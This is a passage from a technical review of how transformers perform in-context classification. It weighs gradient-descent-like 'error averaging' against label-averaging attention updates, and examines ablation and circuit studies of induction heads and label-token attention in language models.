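Wang and colleagues prove that the weights for this rule are a stationary point of the training loss, so a small change to the weights has no first-order effect on the loss. Training could therefore end at gradient descent, but the theorem doesn't show that it does, and a stationary point can also be a saddle. The theorem assumes inputs with no preferred direction, exact cross-attention, and self-attention scores that depend only on features. The last assumption matters most here because it rules out the label-agreement term that defines the coupled update.

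Wang and colleagues also ran experiments on synthetic data, with ten examples per prompt and up to 25 classes. They compared networks whose weights were restricted to the gradient-descent form with networks of the same design whose weights were all free to vary. With enough training prompts, the free one-layer network reached about the same accuracy and loss as the restricted one, and in a smaller example its weights also matched the gradient-descent construction. The free two-block network caught up too, but it needed more than 25,000 training prompts, while the restricted one needed fewer than 5,000. Similar accuracy is weaker evidence than similar weights that a free network learned the algorithm, and these networks had storage and a cross-attention layer designed for it. Still, extra layers helped in these experiments, and the freely trained networks ended up performing like error averaging.

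The restricted network was trained on 900 ImageNet classes and tested on 100 others. Each prompt contained ten images from each of five classes, and a standard vision network turned each image into 512 features. With one block, the restricted network was slightly less accurate than linear probing, which trains a new linear classifier for every prompt. With two or three blocks, it matched linear probing almost exactly across 2,048 test prompts, without changing any weights. Error averaging therefore works well on real image features, but the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary transformer would learn it, because the design imposed the algorithm.

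The text experiments used one-layer models trained on children's stories, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and eight attention heads. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 200 story endings per model marks out of ten for grammar, consistency, plot and creativity. The gradient-descent model had about 8,000 attention parameters, against 6 million in a standard transformer, and scored somewhat lower. Adding an MLP nearly closed the gap. Both models scored well below the real endings, and both often repeated themselves. Because the models had only one layer, these experiments can't distinguish error averaging from label averaging.

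### Attention to the worst-classified examples

Zhang and Cao found a version of gradient descent that needs neither cross-attention nor stored predictions. There are two classes, with labels $y_i = \pm 1$, and a weight vector $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$. The margin of an example is $m_i = y_i\,\theta^\top x_i$, which is positive if the prediction is right. They use the exponential loss,

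$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-m_i}, \qquad \nabla L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-m_i}\, y_i x_i .$$

Dividing the gradient by the loss cancels the factor $1/n$ and leaves

$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{-m_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{-m_k}}\; y_i x_i .$$

The fraction is a softmax over the negative margins. An attention layer can therefore compute this step exactly if one token holds $\theta$, each example's token holds $y_i x_i$, and the scores are the negative inner products of $\theta$ with each $y_i x_i$. The residual connection adds the result, times a learning rate, to $\theta$.

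A correctly classified example with a margin of 2 and a misclassified one with a margin of $-1$ get weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, so most of the step comes from the misclassified example. The match depends on the choice of loss. With the usual logistic loss, the two factors would be 0.12 and 0.73, which don't sum to one, so a softmax over the margins doesn't produce them. Zhang and Cao call the method logistic regression loosely, as is common in this field.

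As $\theta$ grows, attention concentrates on the examples nearest the boundary. If $\theta$ has length 50, and two examples' margins divided by that length differ by 0.1, the closer example gets about 148 times the weight. The direction of $\theta$ tends to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary through the origin that stays as far as possible from the nearest example. After $L$ layers with a fixed learning rate, the difference between the two is at most on the order of $\log n/L$. Plain gradient descent has a rate of $\log\log L/\log L$, which only falls from 0.28 to 0.19 between a thousand and a million steps. Without normalisation to keep them large, its steps become tiny once the examples are well classified.

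Zhang and Cao also prove that training can produce their layer. They train a single layer, starting from zero weights, to reproduce one step of ordinary gradient descent from a random $\theta$ of length one. By symmetry, only two numbers in the weight matrices change. For Gaussian inputs with variance $\sigma^2$, and enough examples relative to the dimension, these numbers converge to values near $\eta e^{\sigma^2/2}$ and 1, where $\eta$ is the learning rate of the gradient-descent step. The trained layer takes a normalised step, although the step it was trained to reproduce is not normalised.

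Zhang and Cao suggest that transformers may therefore discover algorithms that differ from the ones they learn from, but there is a simpler explanation. The softmax makes the weights sum to one, so this layer cannot take an unnormalised step. In high dimensions, the loss at a random starting vector is also close to $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ for almost every prompt. Dividing by the loss and multiplying the learning rate by this constant therefore changes little, and the teacher's and student's steps are nearly identical on the training data. They differ when the layer runs repeatedly and the loss falls. In tests with 500 examples and inputs from three new distributions, the repeated layer closely followed normalised gradient descent and did better than plain gradient descent.

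The result does not yet cover ordinary in-context classification. Each token arrives with its features already multiplied by its label. Zhang and Cao show that a small network could do this multiplication, but not that training would produce such a network. The output is a weight vector instead of a class, and the prompt contains no query. The theorem also needs a gradient-descent teacher. In one experiment without this teacher, Zhang and Cao trained networks that apply the same layer 5, 10 or 20 times, using the true direction of $\theta$ as the target. Deeper networks had a lower loss, and the weights of the 20-layer one followed the pattern of the construction. This is better evidence that training favours error averaging, but the training target still came from the true weight vector, which is not available to a classifier trained on class labels.

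### Where the two rules disagree

Error averaging and the coupled update assign influence to examples differently. In Wang and colleagues' rule, similarity depends only on features, and an example contributes less as its prediction improves. In the coupled update, similarity also depends on labels, and a well-classified example keeps contributing, while its label state grows at every layer. In Zhang and Cao's version, labels affect attention only by determining which examples $\theta$ gets wrong.

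The difference is visible in a prompt with repeated examples, such as three identical examples of class A and one of class B. All vectors have length one. Each A example has an inner product of 0.2 with the B example. The query has an inner product of 0.5 with each A example and 0.6 with the B example, so it is slightly closer to B. The table shows gradient descent on the squared error, with labels of $+1$ for A and $-1$ for B and $\eta/n = 0.3$. The last column shows the coupled update with the scalars from the earlier simulations, $(\alpha,\gamma,\alpha',\gamma') = (1, 5, 0.08, 0.1)$.

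| Layer | Error on each A example before the step | Error on the B example before the step | Gradient descent: query's score after the step (positive means A) | Coupled update: query's attention to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.16 | −0.88 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.07 | −0.64 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.46 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.03 | −0.33 | −0.01 | 0.97 |

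Both rules first favour A because it has more examples. Gradient descent soon fits those examples, and from then on the B example has more influence on the query. By the fifth layer the prediction has switched to B. With more layers the score approaches $-0.125$, however many copies of the A example the prompt contains. The maximum-margin separator also puts the query in B. Under the coupled update, all three copies of the A example keep contributing to the prediction, and the label feedback increases A's lead.

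Lutz and colleagues call gradient descent a misleading abstraction for in-context classification. In their main text, they support this by showing that the coupled update closely follows the trained networks, but they don't fit a gradient-descent rule to the same networks for comparison. The design of the networks may also have favoured their conclusion. Each token has room for its features and one label state, and there is no MLP or cross-attention, so the networks could not store a label, a prediction and a score separately, as Wang and colleagues' rule requires.

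However, a simpler form of error averaging was available. If $\gamma$ is zero and $\gamma'$ is negative, the coupled update subtracts a local average of the labels from each example's label state, leaving a residual. The query then collects scores with the wrong sign, which a later layer would have to reverse. The signs of $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ in each trained layer are therefore evidence about which rule a network follows.

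A fairer test would train a transformer with MLPs and spare room in its tokens, using only the query's class as the target, so that both algorithms are possible. Comparing outputs alone might not settle the matter, since Deutch and colleagues (2024) found that apparent matches with gradient descent can depend on the measure of similarity. Three interventions would be more direct:

- **Change one example's label and leave its features alone.** Under the rule of Wang and colleagues, the first layer's attention weights stay the same. Under the coupled update, the example gets more weight from its new class and less from its old one.
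- **Add copies of an example that the network already classifies well.** Under error averaging, their effect on the query should fade in later layers. Under label averaging, it should persist or grow.
- **Find where the network stores its prediction for a context example, and replace it with the true label halfway through.** Under error averaging, that example should stop affecting the query in the next layer. Under label averaging, the replacement should not remove its vote, and there may be no separate prediction to replace.

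## Attention heads that match examples and copy their labels

Research on language models usually starts with individual attention heads rather than a learning algorithm. Researchers look for match-and-copy heads, which find context examples that resemble the query and pass on their labels. They then remove or alter these heads to see whether the prediction changes. This copying is a form of averaging, because a match-and-copy head computes a weighted vote in which a few examples get nearly all the weight.

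### Induction heads

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, and A has just appeared again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token's predecessor into the token. The induction head can then search for tokens whose predecessor resembles the current token, and copy what they contain. Real prompts require the earlier head because the label token "foo" at first contains nothing about the sentence before it, so the induction head's query has nothing to match. The simplified prompts in the theoretical work don't require it, because each token contains both an example's features and its label.

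*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022) argues that these heads play a major role in the in-context learning of large models, even when a pattern repeats only roughly. It defines in-context learning broadly, as a lower loss on tokens late in a text than on early ones. The paper reports that models acquire most of this ability during the phase of training when induction heads form. A change to the architecture that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when the ability appeared.

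*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic token sequences no better than chance when the outputs of all their induction heads were set to zero. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. But classifying sentences is a harder case because two complaints about a restaurant may share no words.

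### A small network that learns to copy

In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) trained a network with two attention layers of one head each, followed by a small MLP. A prompt contains eight items, each followed by its label, and then the query. Items from the same class are nearly identical vectors, and at least one item shares the query's class. The network can therefore answer either by memorising the label of each class or by copying the label from the prompt. To detect copying, Reddy tested the network on new classes with random labels.

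Accuracy on new classes rose slowly and then jumped to 100%. In the slow phase, the network picked a random label from the prompt, which is right one time in eight instead of one in 32. At the jump, each token in the first layer began to attend to the token before it, so each label token received the content of its item. In the second layer, the query began to attend to the label token whose item matched the query.

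Reddy reproduced this behaviour with a much simpler model of the two layers. Let $p$ be the share of first-layer attention that a label token gives to its own item, and let $\beta$ be the scale of the second layer's scores. With $N$ examples, of which one matches, the query receives approximately

$$w = \frac{e^{\beta p}\,\ell_{\text{match}} + \sum_{\text{others}} \ell_k}{e^{\beta p} + 2N},$$

where each $\ell$ is a label vector and $2N$ counts all the other tokens. This is the softmax vote of a single attention layer, with a similarity of $p$ for the matching example and zero for everything else.

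The formula also helps explain the jump. With eight examples and $\beta = 5$, the right label gets 88% of the attention if $p = 0.95$, but only 10% if the first layer attends evenly and $p = 1/9$. If $\beta = 0$, it gets 6% whatever the first layer does. Each layer therefore helps very little until the other has learned. Reddy's analysis adds that the benefit of better attention also depends on the classifier, which learns to recognise the labels during the slow phase. When every prompt contained all the possible labels once, which removes the slow phase, only two of six runs learned to copy.

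*Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) finds the same circuit in a special case of a broader task. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that longer contexts make this circuit form later.

The second layer copies a single label because one example stands out. Two items from the same class have an inner product of about 0.99, while items from different classes have inner products near zero, so any large $\beta$ gives almost the same answer. In the task of Dragutinović and colleagues, similarity falls off gradually, and the trained layer spread its attention over several neighbours. Copying from the nearest example and kernel smoothing use the same formula with different values of $\beta$, and they are hard to tell apart on Reddy's task.

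### How label tokens receive and pass on information

Language models also seem to join text and label at the label tokens. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, and the larger GPT-J. Their prompts contained one example per class for tasks such as identifying a news story's topic. When they stopped label words from attending to earlier text in the first five layers, the predictions changed considerably. Doing this in the last five layers, or isolating random other words instead, had almost no effect.

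In deep layers, the final token's attention to each label word predicted the model's answer fairly well. The area under the ROC curve approached 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore treat attention as a classifier that gives each class a probability roughly equal to the attention weight on its label. With one example per class, this is the softmax vote. They also trained multipliers for these weights on four extra examples per class, which raised average accuracy by 16.7%. Adjusting the attention weights is therefore useful, but the gain doesn't establish that the model classifies this way, because extra training could help under many mechanisms.

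Cho, Kato and colleagues, in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, keep the central role of label tokens but add a stage before them. Their circuit has three steps:

1. The model encodes each text in the connecting token after it, such as a colon.
2. Attention heads copy this encoding into the label token, which then holds both the text's meaning and the label.
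3. Induction heads at the end of the prompt find label tokens whose texts resemble the query, and copy their labels.

The study used Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets, mostly with four examples per prompt. To test the encoding step, it compared the models' hidden states with the output of a separate model built to represent sentences. The hidden state at the connecting token matched that output better than the one at the label token did. The match also improved when more examples came before the text, so context already helps at the encoding stage. In the second step, the heads copied the text about as often when the label was wrong as when it was right.

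The third step is less reliable than in a small network. More than half of the heads that attended strongly to label tokens did not favour the correct label, and attention averaged over all heads was close to random. A head that attends equally to every example is equivalent to a vote with $\beta = 0$, which counts how often each label appears. Cho and colleagues use this to explain why language models tend to predict the most common label in the prompt.

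To test the circuit, they removed the attention connections for each step in all layers of Llama 3 8B. The intact model had an accuracy of 68.55% with four examples.

| Connection removed | Step | Change in accuracy (points) | Change after removing random connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example text to its connecting token | 1 | −30.6 | −1.6 |
| Query text to its connecting token | 1 | −28.4 | −0.6 |
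| Connecting token to label token | 2 | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Label tokens to the query's connecting token | 3 | −10.2 | −0.1 |
| No examples in the prompt, for comparison | – | −17.9 | – |

The largest drops are the least informative about copying, because almost any mechanism would fail if the final token could not read the query. Removing step 3 is a more specific test, and its effect is far larger than the control's. But removing it should have made the examples useless, and the model still did better than with no examples. Removing step 2 lowers accuracy by only 3.4 points, so most of the accuracy does not depend on that connection. The models could also use the meanings of the labels, since the main experiments used ordinary label words.

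Cho and colleagues propose several bypass routes. A prompt with four examples contains a prompt with three, so each connecting token has already made a prediction for its own example. The last connecting token can copy from these predictions without using the label tokens. Blocking attention between connecting tokens reduced performance by up to 1.56 points. The residual connection can also carry the encoded query directly to the output, which would let the model classify the query much as it would without examples. Finally, several copies of the three-step circuit may run in parallel, with different heads performing different steps in the same layer.

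### From twelve heads to about ninety

When labels are arbitrary, a model can't use their meanings to classify examples. In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) used "foo" and "bar" as labels with Llama-7B and GPT-J on five datasets. They identified twelve important heads in each model, about 1% of the heads in Llama-7B, and reported that intervening on them reduced average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%.

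That figure is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so the models had not simply lost the ability to classify. Six of the heads favoured "foo" and six favoured "bar". The 24.4% comes from removing the heads that favoured the correct label in each case. The full results, in per cent, include the other cases.

| Heads removed | Accuracy when "foo" is right | Accuracy when "bar" is right | Mean after removal |
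|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, six "foo" heads | 86.0 → 0.01 | 89.0 → 99.2 | 50 |
| Llama-7B, six "bar" heads | 86.0 → 99.3 | 89.0 → 35.4 | 67 |
| GPT-J, six "foo" heads | 81.4 → 10.6 | 94.1 → 99.9 | 55 |
| GPT-J, six "bar" heads | 81.4 → 98.9 | 94.1 → 51.4 | 75 |

Without its "foo" heads, Llama-7B answered "bar" almost every time. The heads clearly affect how often the model chooses each label, but the main reported figure overstates how much of the classification they do.

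Yu and Ananiadou also found that the value and output matrices in these heads extract the label from each label token, while the query and key matrices determine how much attention that token gets. When they swapped the labels so that the right answer changed from "foo" to "bar", attention to "foo" tokens in the "foo" heads fell by 22% in Llama-7B and 43% in GPT-J. Attention to "bar" tokens in the "bar" heads rose by 91% in Llama-7B and 86% in GPT-J. They conclude that the query and key matrices measure how similar the query input is to each example.

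However, their main prompts always put the two examples of the right class last. A model that just repeated the last label would have scored 100%, and exchanging the labels also changed which label came last. The shift in attention could therefore reflect position as well as similarity. Yu and Ananiadou found a recency effect when they reversed the order of the classes. Removing the position information from the attention scores in these heads made accuracy vary about 17% less between orders.

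Gao and Gao separate labels from similarity more cleanly, mainly in Qwen3-4B. They built pairs of prompts that differ in one way and moved the keys or values at the label tokens from one prompt into the other. The table gives the results for the eight sharpest heads, measured by the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label. The margin is in nats (natural-log units), so a fall of one nat divides the odds of the right label by about 2.7.

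| Change to the prompt | Effect of the changed values | Effect of the changed keys |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels everywhere | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| Replace one sentence with one from the other class | +0.10 | −0.55 |

This supports Yu and Ananiadou's proposal that the value holds the label and the key holds the class of the preceding sentence. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class into the label token, and about ninety heads in later layers then match it with the query.

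Gao and Gao did not find a similarly small set of decisive heads. Removing any one of the ninety matching heads lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats, while removing twenty of them together lowered it by 0.74. Removing twenty random heads had almost no effect. Gao and Gao also found 24 heads that work against the most recent label. Removing these raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, but the model became biased toward whichever label appeared last. The two studies used different models and removal methods, so their head counts aren't directly comparable.

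### Does the attention behave like a kernel?

*Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) connects language models directly to kernel smoothing. Its theorem assumes that pretraining text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which a sequence of unseen states generates the words. As the number of examples grows, the ideal Bayesian prediction approaches a similarity-weighted average of the labels. One part of the error does not shrink with more examples, and this part grows as the task differs more from the pretraining text. The theorem describes an ideal predictor, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the link to attention is a loose analogy.

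The experiment used the attention weights of each head in GPT-J to average the labels of the context examples. On film reviews, the averages from some heads in layers 16 to 21 agreed with the model's answer up to 89.2% of the time and with the true label up to 86.4%. The model itself was right 89.6% of the time. A single head's attention can therefore contain nearly enough information to classify the review. But these are the best of 448 heads on a task with two classes, and accurate heads would tend to agree with an accurate model even if the model didn't use them.

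Kernel smoothing also gives the same answer for any order of the examples, whereas a language model's answer can change with the order. Han and colleagues list this and the models' tolerance of random labels as unsolved problems. A weighted vote can depend on order if the measure of similarity includes position, as Cho and colleagues found for the encoded texts. They also suggest that the text and label information in a label token partly overlap, so a wrong label weakens the evidence from its own text.

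Gao and Gao test the form of the weights more closely. Suppose a prompt has $N$ labels, of which $n$ follow sentences from the query's class. If all matching labels have the same score $L$, and all other labels have a score of zero, a head's total attention to the matching labels should be

$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N-n) + R},$$

where $R$ covers all the other tokens. With constants fitted to each head on prompts with twelve examples, the formula was accurate to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B. It also predicted prompts with one example per class quite well, with a median error of 0.07.

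The formula failed with 18 examples, where its median error was 0.15 and it nearly always predicted too much attention. One head gave the matching labels 18% of its attention when there were six of them and 19% when there were nine. Its attention to the first token of the prompt also stayed roughly constant. The scores therefore adjust to the length of the prompt, which they would not do with a fixed kernel. The head could still be taking a weighted vote, since the balance between classes could stay the same while the total attention to labels is fixed.

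In the stylised networks, the query always receives some average of the context examples' values. A head in Qwen3-4B can instead put most of its attention on the first token, which Gao and Gao call the sink, and copy almost nothing. This happens when no label in the prompt repeats, a case in which kernel smoothing would still average the labels. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two and 96% with six.

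Gao and Gao traced part of this to a signal that lowers the sink's score once a label has repeated. To find out where such a signal might come from, they trained small transformers from scratch. The signal did not appear when copying always gave the right answer, but it appeared in all four successful runs in which prompts without repeated labels had unpredictable answers. Models probably learn a threshold like this from text in which copying often fails, and they don't need it for the copying itself.

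### Circuits in which the examples affect one another

Copying labels cannot explain how a model does a task when the answer is not in the prompt. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied five tasks in Google's Gemma-2 2B: copying a word, capitalising it, changing a verb to the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. If the country is France, for example, "Paris" may not be in the prompt, so the model has to work out the task from the examples and apply it.

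One experiment tested whether a proposed circuit, meaning a set of connections between positions, is enough on its own to perform a task. Every connection outside the circuit was cut by replacing the keys and values that one position receives from another with those from a prompt of random words. In the simplest circuit, each answer can attend to its own input, and the final token can attend to the query and all the answers, but there are no connections between examples. This circuit retained at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on the capitalisation and capitals tasks.

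Connections between examples closed most of the gap. With ten examples, the larger circuits kept at least 90% of the full accuracy, including in Gemma-2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. In lower layers, later examples receive information from earlier ones, mostly about what kind of words are used as inputs and outputs. Higher layers then combine the examples into a description of the task, known in other research as a task vector or function vector.

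This exchange matters more when examples are ambiguous. A verb such as "put" has the same present and past form, so the example fits both the past-tense task and plain copying. When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous, the full model was right 95% of the time, but the circuit without exchange between examples was right only 56% of the time. Adding connections between neighbouring examples raised the circuit's accuracy to 68%, and a larger set of connections raised it to 89.9%. Bakalova and colleagues found that the important changes happen in the unambiguous examples, which come to outweigh the ambiguous ones.

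The coupled update also changes the examples before they reach the query, so these results count against the idea that one vote over unchanged examples explains everything. They do not show that examples of the same class move closer together, because these tasks have no classes and the causal mask lets information pass only from earlier examples to later ones.

The attention weights also depended on different information. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the attention keys or queries with ones from another valid prompt for the same task, accuracy hardly changed. The heads that combine the examples therefore don't need to favour those most similar to the query. Gao and Gao found the opposite for classification. Two heads in Qwen3-4B write the query's class into the final token. Replacing their outputs with those from a prompt whose query belongs to the other class produced 40% of the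 full change in the answer, and 93% of that effect disappeared when the attention queries in later layers stayed fixed.

The tasks probably explain the difference. Every country–capital pair illustrates the same rule, so it hardly matters which one gets more attention. When the labels are "foo" and "bar", the model must give more weight to one group of examples to choose a label. Similarity-based attention may therefore be common in classification but not a general feature of in-context learning.

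### What head interventions leave open

Comparing outputs, as Han and colleagues did, can show that a formula predicts a model's answers, while interventions can show which stored information those answers depend on. If removing a connection does damage, however, that only shows that the model uses it. Bakalova and colleagues therefore object that the ablations of the three-step circuit do not establish that the circuit is sufficient. Gao and Gao tested sufficiency at the final token and found that 79 heads alone kept about 60% of the margin. A later set of 189 heads produced a larger margin than the full model, because many of the omitted heads reduce the margin.

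Neither kind of test shows conclusively how similarity affects the weights. When Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with another from the same class, the margin changed by only 0.08 nats on average. They take this to mean that only the sentence's class affects the answer. But under kernel smoothing, some replacements would be closer to the query and others further away, so their effects could cancel out on average. Comparing each replacement's effect on the margin with its similarity to the query would be more informative.

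It is also unclear whether labels affect attention as the coupled update requires, with a small lead for "foo" in the query's label state drawing more attention to other "foo" examples at the next layer. In Qwen3-4B, later heads respond to the labels that earlier heads have collected. Changing the outputs of twenty matching heads moved the margin by 1.08 nats, but only by 0.81 when the inputs to attention in the last six layers were held fixed. Gao and Gao interpret those later heads as converting the collected labels into an answer. Detecting label feedback would require adding a small amount of "foo" to the final token and measuring whether later heads attend more to "foo" examples.

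Gao and Gao report no step that resembles gradient descent, but their interventions did not target the prediction error on each context example. The nearly constant attention to matching labels would also make a test with repeated examples harder to interpret. Each extra copy would have less influence under a vote with a fixed total weight, just as it would under error averaging.

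## How closely the extracted update matches the trained network

Experiments on attention heads in language models leave part of each answer unexplained. Lutz and colleagues present the coupled update as a complete description of a much smaller network, so anyone can test it by running it in the network's place. They report close agreement, but their most demanding tests compare the ordinary network with the symmetrised one, not with the update.

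### Three comparisons

The argument holds only if the symmetrised network behaves like the ordinary one, keeps that behaviour when a few values replace its weights, and yields an update that also behaves like the ordinary network.

| What is compared | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and symmetrised network | Probability of the correct class, averaged over five training runs | R² above 0.96 |
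| Ordinary and symmetrised network | Sensitivity to the query | Rank correlation above 0.95 |
| Ordinary and symmetrised network | Influence of each context example | Rank correlation about 0.8 |
| Symmetrised network with all its weights and with four values per matrix | Accuracy | Essentially the same |
| Ordinary network and update with three scalars per matrix | Probability of the correct class | R² about 0.96 |
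| Ordinary network and update with two scalars per matrix | Probability of the correct class | R² about 0.9 |

For the update, Lutz and colleagues report agreement only between probabilities. The evidence that it relies on the same examples as the ordinary network is therefore indirect, because it comes from comparing each of them with the symmetrised network. Correlations can weaken across such comparisons. If A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C could be as low as 0.28. The correlation here is probably much higher, but running the two sensitivity tests on the update would settle the question.

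### What the tests measure

Each test starts from the query's class scores $s$. The probability test takes the softmax of the scores and looks at the entry for the correct class. The query test takes the gradient $\nabla_{x_q} s_c$ for every class $c$, which gives the direction in which a small change to the query would raise that class's score fastest. The influence test does something similar for the context examples:

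$$S_{c,i} = \|\nabla_{x_i} s_c\| .$$

With three classes, seven features and 64 examples, the query test compares 21 numbers per prompt and the influence test compares 192.

For a one-layer vote with scale $\beta$ and confidence constant $c_\eta$, both gradients have simple formulas. Let $v_c$ be the share of the vote for class $c$, $m_c$ the attention-weighted mean of the examples in that class, and $m$ the attention-weighted mean of all the examples. Then

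$$\nabla_{x_q} s_c = c_\eta\,\beta\, v_c\,(m_c - m), \qquad S_{c,i} = c_\eta\,\beta\, a_{qi}\,|y_{i,c} - v_c|\,\|x_q\| .$$

The query gradient points from the centre of all the examples towards the centre of class $c$. An example's influence is its attention weight times the difference between its label and the vote. This difference looks like the error term in gradient descent, but the network here only averages labels. A fading influence score alone therefore does not show that a network is averaging errors.

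Influence scores also discard the direction in which the class scores respond when an example moves. They record only the strength of the response, and rank correlation then keeps only the order of those strengths. In the one-layer vote, $\beta$ determines whether one example dominates or many share the influence, but the order of influence among examples with the same label is the same for every positive $\beta$. The test could therefore miss much of the difference between copying the nearest label and averaging over a wide neighbourhood.

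Lutz and colleagues report two baselines for these correlations. When the same network receives two unrelated prompts, the correlations are close to zero, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the agreement. When two ordinary networks with different random starting weights receive the same prompt, they agree about as well as an ordinary and a symmetrised network do. A correlation of 0.8 for influence is therefore about as high as one could expect.

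### Averages over training runs

The R² of 0.96 is for averages over five networks of each kind, and averaging removes some of the differences that come from random starting weights. Individual networks could therefore match noticeably less well. For example, suppose each network's probability is a part common to all the networks plus independent noise of the same size for every network, and take R² as the squared correlation. An R² of 0.96 between two averages of five networks would then correspond to an R² of about 0.82 between individual networks. This is only an illustration, since some of the difference could be systematic.

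Averages are reasonable for the claim about symmetrisation, because variation between starting weights would otherwise obscure whether the random permutations push training towards a different solution. Explaining what one network does on one prompt requires the individual comparison.

Lutz and colleagues also varied the number of layers (2 to 16), features (6 to 18) and context examples (8 to 40), and the margin between the classes (0 to 1). The accuracy curves of the ordinary and symmetrised networks were indistinguishable throughout, so it is unlikely that the permutations help or hurt only in the standard setting. But the curves show only accuracy, so they provide little evidence about the algorithm.

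### An unexplained drop

Each matrix can be reduced to three scalars, one for the diagonal of the feature block and two for the label block. The update that uses them agrees with the ordinary network about as well as the full symmetrised network does. Fixing the off-diagonal part of the label block at $-1/K$ leaves two scalars and lowers R² from about 0.96 to about 0.9. Lutz and colleagues call this a modest drop, though it raises the unexplained share of the variation from 4% to 10%. If the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, the typical discrepancy grows from 0.06 to about 0.09.

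It is odd that R² drops at all. The two versions should differ only by a constant added to every entry of the label block. When every example has a label, such a constant does not affect the predictions, which is also why centring is harmless. The predictions should therefore stay the same as long as $\gamma$ does, and a least-squares fit of the two-scalar form to the three-scalar one leaves $\gamma$ unchanged.

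Something else must differ between the two versions, perhaps how Lutz and colleagues estimated the scalars. They don't explain the drop. If the cause is a poor estimate of $\gamma$, the figure of 0.9 understates how well the two-scalar rule can describe the network.

### Retraining with wrong labels and new boundaries

A simplified rule is more convincing if it also describes networks that weren't used to find it. Lutz and colleagues trained new networks on variants of the task, including one with missing labels, and looked for the same pattern in the weights.

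In the label-noise variant, each context example has a 30% chance of receiving a wrong label, chosen at random from the other classes. The ordinary network was about as accurate as logistic regression and the support vector machine. The symmetrised network gave closely matching probabilities, and its weights fell into the same groups as before.

Label averaging can tolerate this much noise for a simple reason. With three balanced classes, the examples labelled A are on average 70% true members of A and 15% members of each of the other two classes. The inputs have a mean of zero, so the true class centroids sum to zero, and the centroid of the examples labelled A is

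$$0.7\,\mu_A + 0.15\,(\mu_B + \mu_C) = 0.7\,\mu_A - 0.15\,\mu_A = 0.55\,\mu_A .$$

On average, the noise shortens every centroid to 55% of its length and leaves its direction unchanged, but a prompt with about 21 examples per label will deviate from this average. The theorem about the query doesn't apply, because mislabelled examples break its separation conditions. In the label-driven limit, a mislabelled example keeps its wrong label at every layer, so any robustness has to come from averaging rather than from correcting labels.

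Logistic regression also reaches similar accuracy despite the noise. The experiment is therefore consistent with label averaging, but it isn't evidence against error averaging.

In the other variant, the classes are Voronoi cells around five random points. The probabilities of the ordinary and symmetrised networks agreed with an R² above 0.95 after averaging over training runs, and the weights showed the same pattern as before.

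This task is closer to the original than it may seem. Let the sites be $u_1,\dots,u_K$. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\arg\min_c \|x-u_c\|^2 = \arg\max_c \left(u_c^\top x - \tfrac12\|u_c\|^2\right),$$

so the rule is still linear apart from a constant for each class. If all the sites had the same length, it would reduce to the original rule. The trained network beat nearest-neighbour methods with one and five neighbours, but logistic regression would have been a tougher baseline. With a constant term for each class, it can represent these boundaries exactly.

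### Why the weight pattern recurs

Lutz and colleagues chose the four groups of weights after looking at trained matrices, so the pattern could be a coincidence specific to one task. Finding the same pattern in new networks is better evidence. However, the random permutations impose part of the pattern regardless of the task, since a perfectly permutation-symmetric matrix has only six free numbers.

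The data account for much of the rest. In all of these tasks, the inputs are Gaussian, and the class directions or sites favour no direction in space. Suppose a layer treats all directions alike, as well as all classes. Then its score matrix must satisfy

$$\begin{pmatrix} Q & 0\\ 0 & P\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} S \begin{pmatrix} Q & 0\\ 0 & P\end{pmatrix} = S$$

for every rotation $Q$ of the features and every permutation $P$ of the classes. The only matrices that do so have the form

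$$S = \begin{pmatrix} \alpha I_d & 0\\ 0 & \gamma I_K + \mu\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\end{pmatrix},$$

and the same is true of the update matrix. With every example labelled, $\mu$ has no effect on the predictions. Two scalars per matrix remain, just as in the coupled update.

Every single-head attention layer with these symmetries is therefore a coupled update for some choice of scalars. Training didn't have to find the symmetric solution, so it is still informative that the symmetrised network found it and that the ordinary network behaves almost the same way. But we can't identify the algorithm from the recurring pattern, because the family of coupled updates also includes elimination and the simple form of error averaging with $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma' < 0$.

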